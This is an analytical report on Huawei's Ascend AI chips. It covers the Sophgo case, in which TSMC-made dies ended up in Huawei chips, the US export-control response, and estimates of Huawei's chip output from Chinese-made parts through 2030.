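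To identify a die's maker, analysts open the package, photograph the bare die and cut thin slices through it for an electron microscope. Each foundry's process has its own combination of pitches, layer thicknesses and transistor shapes, so the analysts compare their measurements with those of dies whose maker they already know. SMIC and TSMC dies are fairly easy to tell apart. According to Ahmad and Wagner, for example, the second layer of wires has a pitch of 42 nm on SMIC's N+2 and 57 nm on TSMC's N6. The difference is much larger than normal measurement error, so the identification is probably sound, although outsiders can't check which features TechInsights relied on.

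A teardown can identify who made the dies in one chip, but not how many similar dies exist or what share of all 910Bs contain them. Suppose analysts chose five 910Bs at random and found TSMC dies in every one. At the 95% confidence level, SMIC could still have made the dies in up to 45% of all 910Bs. With ten chips the upper limit would be 26%, and with thirty about 10%. Real samples are less informative because analysts take whatever chips they can get, and several may come from the same batch.

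A microscope can't show who ordered a die or how it reached Huawei. A foundry's records can help identify the customer, because the foundry keeps the layout of each chip it makes and knows who paid for it. In an April 2025 Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, two people familiar with the matter said that a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B.

### Sophgo and the halt in shipments

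In October 2024, TSMC told the US and Taiwanese governments that one type of chip it had made for a customer might have reached a restricted company or ended up in such a company's product, according to TSMC's *2024 Annual Report*. The passage about this notice does not mention Sophgo or Huawei. TSMC also suspended shipments to Sophgo, which denied that month having any business relationship with Huawei.

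In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping customers in China any chips at 7 nm or below that could be used for AI. In January 2025 it added Sophgo to the Entity List, which already included Huawei. By April an unnamed Taiwanese official had acknowledged to the *New York Times* that the chips "ended up in the hands of Huawei", according to CSIS.

Accounts differ on what kind of company Sophgo was. CSIS writes of Huawei "shell companies", whereas Reuters calls Sophgo a design company. *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), links Sophgo with Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines, and says Huawei also obtained TSMC wafers through many other established Chinese design firms. The difference affects which checks could have worked, because a foundry might notice that a new customer has no staff or products, but an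 established designer would pass that test.

The route from Sophgo to Huawei is the least documented part of the case. Officials infer it from the matching design and from where the dies were found. Their accounts do not describe how the dies changed hands or who paid for them. Sophgo's denial is hard to reconcile with the matching design, but the public evidence does not show what its managers knew.

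In August 2025 TechInsights (2025) announced that it had completed its first analyses of the Ascend 910C, the later chip that combines two 910B logic dies. The announcement did not name the dies' maker, but Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the 910C found TSMC had made them too. So Huawei was still using TSMC dies in its best product after the shipments had stopped.

### How many dies did Huawei get?

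The public estimates range from more than 2 million dies to more than 2.9 million. CSIS gave the lower figure in March 2025, citing government officials, who also said that Huawei had all the dies. A month later Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips that matched Sophgo's design and had probably gone to Huawei. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), another SemiAnalysis report, gave the higher figure that September. The estimates are consistent, since "more than 2 million" leaves room for 2.9 million.

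The value of the orders gives a rough check on the figure of 2.9 million dies. In an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), valued the wafers that TSMC made for Sophgo at roughly $500 million. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 mm², so 2.9 million dies would take up at least 36,000 wafers. TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, but the figures would agree if it charged about $14,000 per wafer, or less if some dies were defective and more wafers were needed.

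| Working dies delivered | Yield | Wafers needed | Implied price per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 million | 100% | 36,000 | $13,800 |
| 2.9 million | 70% | 52,000 | $9,700 |
| 2.9 million | 50% | 73,000 | $6,900 |
| 2 million | 100% | 25,000 | $20,000 |
| 2 million | 70% | 36,000 | $14,000 |
| 2 million | 50% | 50,000 | $10,000 |

The higher count is therefore possible only if TSMC charged less than about $13,800 per wafer. At $15,000, the money would have bought 33,000 wafers, which have room for only 2.7 million dies. A yield of 70% is plausible because TSMC had been making 7 nm chips since 2018 and its process was mature. By the formula in the last section, this yield would require about 0.05 defects per square centimetre, a fifth of the density that Epoch AI's example implies for SMIC. Designers can also disable faulty cores, which would raise the share of usable dies. The count and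 the value are consistent if the price was around $10,000, but confirming that would require the contract price.

Even if the two figures fit well, that would be limited support, because they are not independent. Moolenaar's letter cites SemiAnalysis for the $500 million, and SemiAnalysis also published the count of 2.9 million. The $500 million is also exactly half of the $1 billion penalty that Reuters had reported, and the maximum fine is twice the value of the illegal transactions, so someone may have calculated one dollar amount from the other.

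The estimates may also be counts of different things. If 2.9 million was the number of dies on the wafers and 70% of them worked, Huawei would have had about 2 million good dies, close to the officials' figure. That is only a guess, and Patel and colleagues write that Huawei received the full 2.9 million.

The supply was large by any of these estimates. CSIS calculates that 2 million dies would be enough for 1 million Ascend 910Cs before packaging losses. Its industry sources said that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, which would leave 750,000. At the same yield, 2.9 million dies would produce nearly 1.1 million. The chips also needed memory, and Huawei had a stockpile of foreign HBM.

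### Who made most of the 910Bs?

Analysts did not immediately conclude from the teardown that TSMC was Huawei's main supplier. Six days after the news broke, Patel and colleagues put TSMC's supply at thousands of wafers, a "relatively low volume" compared with SMIC's production. They wrote that SMIC had run tens of thousands of wafers of the 910B's compute die on its N+2 and N+3 processes.

By September 2025 SemiAnalysis had reached nearly the opposite view. Its report described a "die bank", a stock of TSMC dies that Huawei relied on through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC struggled to increase production. Patel and colleagues wrote that Ascend production would have been much lower without this stock. They expected it to run out within nine months, or by about June 2026.

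Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one logic die each. They forecast 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs with two dies each. If the other units had one die each, the two years would require about 2 million dies, or 2.4 million if a quarter of the 910Cs failed in packaging. With a stock of 2.9 million TSMC dies, Huawei could have shipped that many chips without any dies from SMIC. This doesn't prove that Huawei used no SMIC dies, and Patel and colleagues count dies from both foundries in their totals.

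The 2024 comparison also counted wafers, which is misleading when yields differ so much. In the last section's example, a SMIC wafer gives 14 working dies of this size, while a TSMC wafer with a 70% yield would give 56. At that SMIC yield, matching 2.9 million dies from TSMC would have taken about 200,000 wafers. The reference to N+3 is another reason to doubt the earlier account, because no teardown found that process in a product until the end of 2025.

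An observer who counted Ascend chips in 2024 and credited them all to SMIC would therefore have greatly overestimated China's domestic production. The TSMC dies show that Huawei used a better supplier when it could, but they are weak evidence of what SMIC could achieve once that supplier was gone. Politicians have since drawn strong conclusions from them. *Moolenaar* (2025), a House Select Committee on China press release about a letter opposing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, quotes the chairman's view that it was "far from clear" whether China could make the 910C at scale, "or even at all". Patel and colleagues had already forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity by the end of 2025.

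### Has the US government fined TSMC?

In April 2025 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo and that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Under the foreign direct product rule, TSMC may not make chips for Huawei, and it needs a licence to make certain advanced chips for any customer in China.

These are separate prohibitions, and a defence against one may not work against the other. TSMC told Reuters that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, was committed to complying with the law and was cooperating with the department. In its annual report, TSMC argues that a foundry has limited information about who uses the products that contain its chips. Both points concern whether TSMC knew that Huawei was the real customer. Heim argued that the design was clearly for AI, so TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered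 in China, whether or not Huawei was involved.

Official documents do not support some later news reports that the US government had fined TSMC. The department had taken no public action when Reuters published its report. It normally starts a case by sending the company a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond. In December 2025, Moolenaar praised the department for "holding TSMC accountable", but the House Select Committee on China's summary of his letter mentioned no fine or settlement.

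A penalty in another case makes a large secret fine even less likely. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for unlawful shipments to SMIC. A note by the law firm Fenwick, *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026), called it the second-highest penalty in the Bureau of Industry and Security's history. The disk-drive maker Seagate had paid more, $300 million, in 2023. If TSMC had already paid $1 billion, the Applied Materials penalty would have ranked third at best.

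In the most recent official description of the case, a letter of 6 August 2026, Moolenaar wrote that TSMC "now faces a potential $1 billion penalty". In its accounts to 30 June 2026, TSMC (2026) lists no export-control penalty among its significant contingent liabilities, the possible costs that a company must disclose before they are certain. The list does not mention the investigation, so it is weak evidence about the likely outcome. The case was probably still open in August 2026, and TSMC had probably not paid a fine.

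### The checks that failed

TSMC relied too much on what its customer told it. The House Select Committee on China says that Sophgo ordered the wafers as if for its own products, and that before 2025 a Chinese company or its front could simply lie to a foundry about a chip's specifications and end user. Patel and colleagues blame TSMC's "weak end customer checks".

The customer's description of the chip mattered because the legal limit depended on performance. Until October 2023, a powerful AI chip could legally be sold to China if its interconnect was slow enough. A designer could therefore have presented a large AI die as legal by understating how fast it would exchange data with other chips. It is not publicly known whether Sophgo did this. TSMC had the layout and could have compared it with the description. The layout was for a 665 mm² die with 25 identical AI cores, which is unlikely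 to be meant for a cheap consumer product.

The size of the order should also have raised questions. Nvidia reportedly shipped about 1 million H20 chips to China in 2024, according to CSIS. Orders for 2 or 3 million large AI dies over about two years would have made Sophgo a rival to Nvidia, the market leader. TSMC could have asked which data centres were buying Sophgo's accelerators, and an inspector could have looked for some of them. Even an established designer that can pass an identity check would have difficulty showing an inspector a million accelerators it never built.

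TSMC lost track of the dies once it had delivered them. Another company could then store them, join them to memory and put them into a package with Huawei's name on it. The US government had little capacity to follow them. According to CSIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security has fewer than 600 staff and a budget of just under $200 million to cover all US exports with both civilian and military uses. Moolenaar's letter says the dies reached Huawei in 2023 and 2024. A private company exposed the scheme by taking apart a finished product, but by then Huawei already had its stock of dies.

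### The foundry due-diligence rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in January 2025 with the foundry due-diligence rule. Foundries and packaging companies that want to export a logic chip made at 16 or 14 nm or below must now presume that it is a restricted AI chip for data centres and needs a licence. The customer's word is no longer enough to overcome that presumption.

A foundry can overcome the presumption by working for designers that the US government has approved, or for others that have been vetted and hold authorised status. For other designers, some ways to overcome it depend on who packages the chip. The rule also requires foundries to send the bureau quarterly reports, so officials no longer have to wait for a teardown to learn that an unfamiliar company is ordering large numbers of advanced dies.

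Under these terms, TSMC could not have accepted Sophgo's order based only on Sophgo's own description. But an approved company can still lie about where its chips will go. CSIS hoped the rule would stop Huawei from using TSMC again, but warned that an approved designer might pass chips to Huawei for enough money. It also warned that Huawei could try the same tactics with Samsung or Intel.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the bureau that the foundry rule did not itself require a licence (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). It relied on a worldwide licence requirement in a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce. Warren argued that foundries might therefore again ship advanced chips to unvetted intermediaries in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia.

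The head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, had testified that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would still be illegal. The supply in the Sophgo case was also illegal, but it happened anyway. A ban on supplying front companies lets the government punish a foundry afterwards, while a licence requirement makes the foundry establish who the customer is before shipping. Moolenaar, who was less alarmed than Warren, called the gap a regulatory ambiguity and wrote that, as far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept to the rule. He asked the bureau to confirm that the rule was still in effect, while Warren requested the bureau's licence data and its correspondence with companies about the rule.

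The new US rule on overseas data centres, which took effect on 19 November 2026, also changed the controls on foundries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the controls on advanced chips that foreign factories make with US technology. The rule gives foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is neither approved nor authorised, and which ways remain depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered.

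The rule closes much of a faster route that foundries and approved packaging companies had used for designers in third countries. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies abroad, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a Korean technology newspaper report on the likely harm to Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers.

Stricter checks also affect many chips unrelated to AI. Three days after the rule took effect, Morales (2026) reported in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* that TSMC had paused shipments to Chinese designers, which now had to prove that their chips complied. The threshold covers processes about a decade old, and the pause threatened supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars. A foundry that cannot trust a customer's description has to examine thousands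 of ordinary designs to find the few restricted ones, or stop serving some customers.

### Does TSMC still make other chips for Huawei?

SemiAnalysis alleges that Huawei continued to obtain other kinds of chips from TSMC after the Sophgo case. In their September 2025 report, Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed TSMC was making the switch chips that connect Ascend processors in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, that shell companies were placing the orders, and that Huawei was stockpiling the chips. They also believed TSMC had made Huawei's data-centre CPU on a 5 nm process, which is more advanced than the one used for the Ascend dies. The report shows a picture of Huawei's Kunpeng 930 processor beside this claim.

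Such chips do not train AI models, but an Ascend system can't run without them. Each one TSMC makes also leaves SMIC more capacity for logic dies. A system that tracked only AI processors would miss this contribution.

TSMC told Reuters five months before this allegation that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. That statement would not rule out orders from an intermediary, since TSMC could have said the same the whole time it was making dies for Sophgo. But the allegation has less support than the Ascend finding. It is stated as a belief and names no intermediary. Even if TSMC did make the chips, that would not prove that the foundry rule had failed, because TSMC could have made some or all of them before January 2025. A teardown of the switch chips and the Kunpeng 930 could show who made them. If TSMC did, investigators would need its order records to find out when and for whom.

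## How many AI chips can Huawei make from Chinese parts alone?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about a million AI chips in 2026 with both logic dies and memory from Chinese factories. Three quarters will use a slower memory that suits only part of the work AI chips do. Only about 240,000 will have Chinese HBM, which makes a chip much better for training models. Huawei does not publish production figures, and the estimated total depends heavily on a type of memory whose maker nobody has publicly confirmed.

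### Output from 2024 to 2026

| Year | Ascend units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | about 200,000 |
| 2025 | 805,000 | about 580,000 |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The 2024 unit count is Patel and colleagues' estimate from the last section, and the 2025 count is their forecast. The 2026 figures are Epoch AI's median estimates. The H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 are a rough conversion that counts a 910B as half a 910C.

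H100-equivalents measure a chip's peak calculating speed relative to Nvidia's H100, which performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. An Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion, so Epoch AI counts it as about 0.51 of an H100. The 910C has no direct support for 8-bit numbers, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 on 16-bit numbers. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei rotating chairman Eric Xu (2025) put the speed of a system of 384 910Cs at 300,000 trillion operations a second, or about 780 trillion per chip. The H100 performs 989 trillion, so a 910C counts as 0.79. The newer 950, which has 40% less logic silicon, therefore counts for less than the 910C, which is why Huawei's computing output grew by only about half from 2025 to 2026 while its unit count nearly doubled.

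Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing capacity of 23 million H100s. Huawei would make a quarter as many chips, with less than 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. The gap in practice is probably wider, because Nvidia's software uses more of its chips' capacity. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

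Huawei itself gave sales figures at its Connect conference in September 2026. Another rotating chairman, David Wang, said the company had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes, systems that link many AI chips, to more than 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips as it targets* (2026). Xu told reporters that these were 384-chip 910C systems, according to 凤凰网's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). If every system was full, they held at least 384,000 chips. A year earlier, Xu had put the total at just over 300 systems, or about 115,000 chips. These numbers are well below the estimates of total production but do not contradict them, because Huawei also sells 910Cs outside supernodes and the numbers are therefore minimums.

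Xu also said that Huawei could not meet demand in China, so it had no plans for a full expansion abroad. He said Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, according to data Huawei had collected, but he gave no percentages. He expected supply to catch up with demand around 2029 worldwide, and possibly later in China.

### Why memory has been the limit

Each 910C needs two logic dies and eight 16 GB stacks of HBM, and Huawei has had more trouble getting the stacks than the dies. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, on top of the stock of dies from TSMC. They still forecast only 805,000 finished chips because there was not enough HBM for the rest. They also report that Chinese negotiators in trade talks with the United States asked for looser controls on HBM, but not for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines,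 which suggests a memory shortage.

Nearly all the HBM in Ascend chips up to 2025 came from abroad. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. The US government announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in those four weeks. Buyers had already been stocking up, because officials and the press had signalled the restrictions months in advance.

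At eight stacks each, 13 million stacks would supply 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates how much of this stockpile was left for 2026 as follows:

- Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million. Other Chinese companies took the rest.
- By the end of 2025 Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight.
- One package in five failed during assembly, and its memory was lost. Huawei therefore used 7.6 million stacks.
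- The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 910Cs, after the same losses.

The result depends heavily on Huawei's assumed share of the stockpile. Huawei would have had enough stacks left for only 150,000 chips if its share was 70%, and for 410,000 if it was 90%.

Some foreign HBM has also reached China since the controls took effect. Epoch AI estimates the amount from unusually high revenues at two distributors of Samsung memory, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues, who had exposed the distributors' trade, believed by September 2025 that it had stopped, but diversion in general continued. A year later, Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers relied increasingly on the grey market, where HBM typically cost several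 times what buyers elsewhere paid.

### HBM from CXMT and XMC

CXMT already makes ordinary memory (DRAM) in very large quantities, but it started late on HBM. Making HBM requires thinning DRAM dies, running vertical connections through them and stacking them without damage. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and that this would rise to 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, or about a fifth of the company's DRAM wafers that year. Epoch AI uses these estimates and assumes that XMC, a smaller Chinese manufacturer, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

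Epoch AI treats 30,000 wafers a month as CXMT's HBM production rate at the end of 2026, and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. The memory in a chip finished in December would then have started as a wafer in July. If CXMT raised production steadily through the year, it was starting fewer than 20,000 HBM wafers a month in July. These two adjustments cut Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would be if 30,000 wafers were counted for all twelve months.

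Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, and that this share falls to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing stacks of eight memory dies than stacks of twelve. Epoch AI therefore expects the Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 that uses HBM, to ship in 2026 with 96 GB of memory instead of the 144 GB Huawei first announced.

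### Which of the 2026 chips are Chinese?

Epoch AI splits Huawei's 2026 output by the source of the memory. The table converts Epoch's unit counts to H100-equivalents at the rates above, and the results add up to Epoch's published total of 880,000.

| Chip | Units | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | not HBM, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 340,000 |
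| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled foreign HBM | 40,000 |

The 910C total is higher than the 280,000 that the stockpile alone would support. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used memory smuggled in 2025 for that year's 910Cs, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips. The old stacks do not fit the 950DT, which needs newer, faster memory.

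The 950PRs and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM appear to have no foreign logic or memory. These 990,000 chips make up two thirds of the total and provide 500,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, about 2% of Nvidia's output. The servers that use them may still need foreign parts, since SemiAnalysis has alleged that TSMC made the switch chips for an earlier Ascend system.

The estimate depends most on whether the 950PR's memory is Chinese, and the evidence for that is indirect. The figure of 750,000 units comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Xu called the chip's memory HiBL 1.0 and described it as Huawei's own low-cost HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper memory common in phones and laptops, or perhaps a custom design from CXMT. The chip's bandwidth is low, and in a purported photograph the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. In early 2026, CXMT was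 producing enough LPDDR to supply hundreds of thousands of these chips. But Huawei has not said who makes the memory, and even if it was designed in China, it could have been made elsewhere. If the memory turned out to be foreign, the number of chips with only Chinese logic and memory would fall from 990,000 to 240,000.

### What the 950PR gives up

The 950PR and the 950DT use the same logic dies and have the same peak calculating speed. But the 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 terabytes of data a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT and about 3.2 for the older 910C.

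How much memory speed matters depends on the task. A language model answers a request in two stages. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. It uses each part of the model it reads from memory on thousands of words, so calculating speed is the main limit and slow memory matters little. In the second, decode, the model writes its answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and the chip has to read the model again for each token. Suppose a chip holds 100 GB of a model. Reading it takes 62.5 milliseconds on a 950PR and 25 milliseconds on a 950DT, so the chips can write at most 16 and 40 tokens a second for one user. A data centre can serve many users each time a chip reads the model, but the 950DT is still two and a half times as fast as long as memory is the limit.

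Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop. It sells the 950DT for decode and training. The two chips count equally in H100-equivalents, so counting the 950PR in full overstates how much training capacity Huawei can supply from Chinese parts.

The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM are equivalent to about half a percent of Nvidia's output. That would still be a lot of chips under an agreement that capped training runs. An H800 has the same peak speed as an H100, so on paper they could match the 2.788 million H800-hours used to train DeepSeek's V3 in about a day. No developer would have all of the chips, but a tenth of them could do it in about ten days. Real performance would be worse, so both times would be longer in practice.

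### Is the 950DT arriving on time?

Epoch AI's estimate includes 320,000 950DTs in 2026. Xu told reporters in September that customers were still testing systems built from the chip, and that large-scale supply would begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Huawei had also announced that Ascend 950 supernodes were already in commercial use at scale, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Both statements can be true if the systems already in use contain 950PRs.

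Some of the 320,000 chips will therefore probably reach customers in 2027. If none were finished in 2026, Huawei's output that year would be 1.18 million units, or about 720,000 H100-equivalents.

Customers already want more 950DTs than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei is also deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 cards based on the Ascend 950, 凤凰网 reports. If that cluster also uses 950DTs, the two projects would need at least 416,000 chips, though neither has to be complete this year.

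Prices have risen accordingly. In September, two sources told Reuters that a 950DT card cost more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), which was 20% to 50% more than Huawei had quoted two months earlier. The Straits Times reported an increase of 60%. Epoch AI had assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, at which the B300 offered 3.4 times as much computation per dollar as the 950DT. If the 950DT costs $37,000 instead, the ratio is about 6.

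### SMIC's capacity and Huawei's own fabs

Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call this a conservative estimate.

The Ascend 950 should need only a small part of that capacity. In Epoch AI's worked example of yield by die area, each wafer supplies enough working dies for 25 packages. If 80% of the packages survive assembly, each wafer yields 20 finished chips. The 1.07 million 950s in the 2026 estimate would then take about 53,500 wafers, or 4,500 a month. If the yield were half as high, they would take 9,000 wafers a month. The 910Cs would need another 6,400 a month if SMIC made all their dies, but Huawei probably still had some TSMC dies at the start of the year.

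Patel and colleagues are more optimistic still. They write that 20,000 wafers would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month, which can't be right for dies the size of the 910C's. A wafer has room for about 80, so 20,000 wafers would hold 1.6 million even if every die worked. With 14 working dies per wafer, as in Epoch AI's example, 20,000 wafers a month would supply about 280,000 dies a month, or 3.4 million a year. That would still be plenty for the 910Cs that Huawei had memory for.

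Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, has said that China's advanced chip capacity cannot meet the needs of both phones and AI chips, according to Huxiu. At 320 working dies per wafer, 50 million phone processors a year would use 13,000 wafers a month, more than all the 950s in the calculation above would need. SMIC also has other customers, and its 60,000 wafers include both N+2 and N+3. If the 950 uses N+3, as Epoch AI believes, Huawei could be short of N+3 wafers while SMIC still has spare N+2 capacity.

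A shortage of HBM should not directly limit the 950PR, which does not use it. Xu nevertheless said that the supply of 950PRs on the market was not very large, and their price rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 by September. Reuters attributed the rise in Ascend prices to the cost of HBM, but for the 950PR the cause could also be a shortage of other kinds of memory, of packaging or of N+3 wafers. Epoch AI could also be wrong about the chip's memory. HBM has clearly limited the 910C and the 950DT, but the evidence does not show what limits the 950PR.

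Huawei's own fabs would add to SMIC's capacity. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that Huawei had bought more than $9 billion worth of chipmaking tools, some to equip these fabs and some to copy. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created, had raised $2.8 billion, which was going into fabs with Huawei staff. Some reports suggested that these fabs together could produce more than SMIC by 2026. There is no public count of their output. Yu's remark, reported in October 2026, suggests that they had not yet ended the shortage.

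### How the 2025 forecast turned out

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025. They thought the foreign HBM would run out by the end of the year, and that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They wrote that Huawei could not make even 1 million chips without more foreign HBM, but thought it could make more than 5 million if memory were not a limit.

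Put into the same unit, their forecast and Epoch AI's later estimate look like this:

| Estimate for 2026 | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | 200,000–240,000 |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Epoch AI, all Chinese memory | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Epoch AI, all memory | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, no memory limit | more than 5 million | more than 3.9 million |

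The two estimates give similar numbers of chips with Chinese HBM but different amounts of computing capacity, because Patel and colleagues counted 910Cs and Epoch AI counts 950DTs. Patel and colleagues' 2025 forecast implies 32 to 38 million gigabytes of Chinese HBM in finished chips, while Epoch AI's estimate implies 23 million. Epoch AI is therefore more pessimistic about Chinese HBM, even though it expects Huawei to make five times as many chips in total.

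Most of the difference in the totals comes from the 950PR. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and for running models at large scale, but Huawei designed the 950PR for the one stage of running a model where slow memory does little harm. The stockpile also lasted longer than they expected. Smuggling, which their forecast explicitly excluded, accounts for some of the rest.

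Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million is an estimate, but it matches the number Huawei expected to ship, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Epoch AI cites. If the total is roughly right, the 2025 forecast's estimate of HBM supply was reasonable, but its chip count was wrong because Huawei could redesign its chips to use less HBM. Other estimates of a country's chip production based on its HBM supply could be wrong for the same reason.

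### Other Chinese AI chips

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI computing capacity. At that share, all Chinese designers together would produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Cambricon's next flagship, the 690, has two logic dies and 196 GB of HBM3, and a securities firm wrote that it had been in volume production since early 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*. Reuters reports that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller designer, has doubled its planned 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips. These companies compete with Huawei for Chinese HBM, and Cambricon also competes with it for SMIC's wafers, so some of their growth would reduce Huawei's output.

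### The roadmap to 2028

Huawei first planned to launch the Ascend 960 in the last quarter of 2027. At Connect 2026 it split the chip into two versions, as it had done with the 950. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that the 960DT, the training version, will arrive three quarters early. However, launch dates are little guide to volume, since large-scale supply of the 950DT may not begin until the quarter in which its successor launches.

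In his 2025 speech, Xu said the 960 would have twice the computing power and memory of the 950. The 970, due in late 2028, would double the computing power again. Per unit of computing power, a 960 with 288 GB of memory would need as much HBM as the 144 GB 950DT and more than the 96 GB version. If HBM is the limit, switching to the 960 would give Huawei fewer, more powerful chips but no more computing power in total. The total could grow only if Huawei got more HBM or used less of it per unit of computing power.

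Huawei's next flagship may also depend more on foreign parts than the 950 does. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that Huawei has told some customers the 960DT will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Both companies say they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. If the report is right, Chinese HBM was still too scarce in late 2026 for Huawei to plan its best chip around it.

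Epoch AI's projection for 2028 leaves out foreign memory altogether. Using only HBM from CXMT and XMC, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents that year, or about a million Ascend 960s. Nvidia would make nearly 100 million. In 2026, the same comparison gives Nvidia almost 200 times Huawei's output. Epoch AI splits the gap into two factors:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
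|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing output | about 200 times | about 100 times |

Huawei would close much of the gap in memory, but Nvidia's chips would improve faster. The projection assumes that HBM still limits Huawei's production in 2028. If Huawei ran short of logic dies or packaging first, it would make less. Smuggled HBM would raise the total, but even if Huawei got ten times as much from smuggling as from Chinese makers in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. That much smuggled HBM would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

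### A scenario for 2030

Epoch AI's rough scenario for 2030 has Huawei making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. It assumes that Chinese companies start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of the year and use 30% of them for HBM. This is deliberately optimistic, since some estimates put China's total DRAM capacity at 1.4 million wafers. Even so, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

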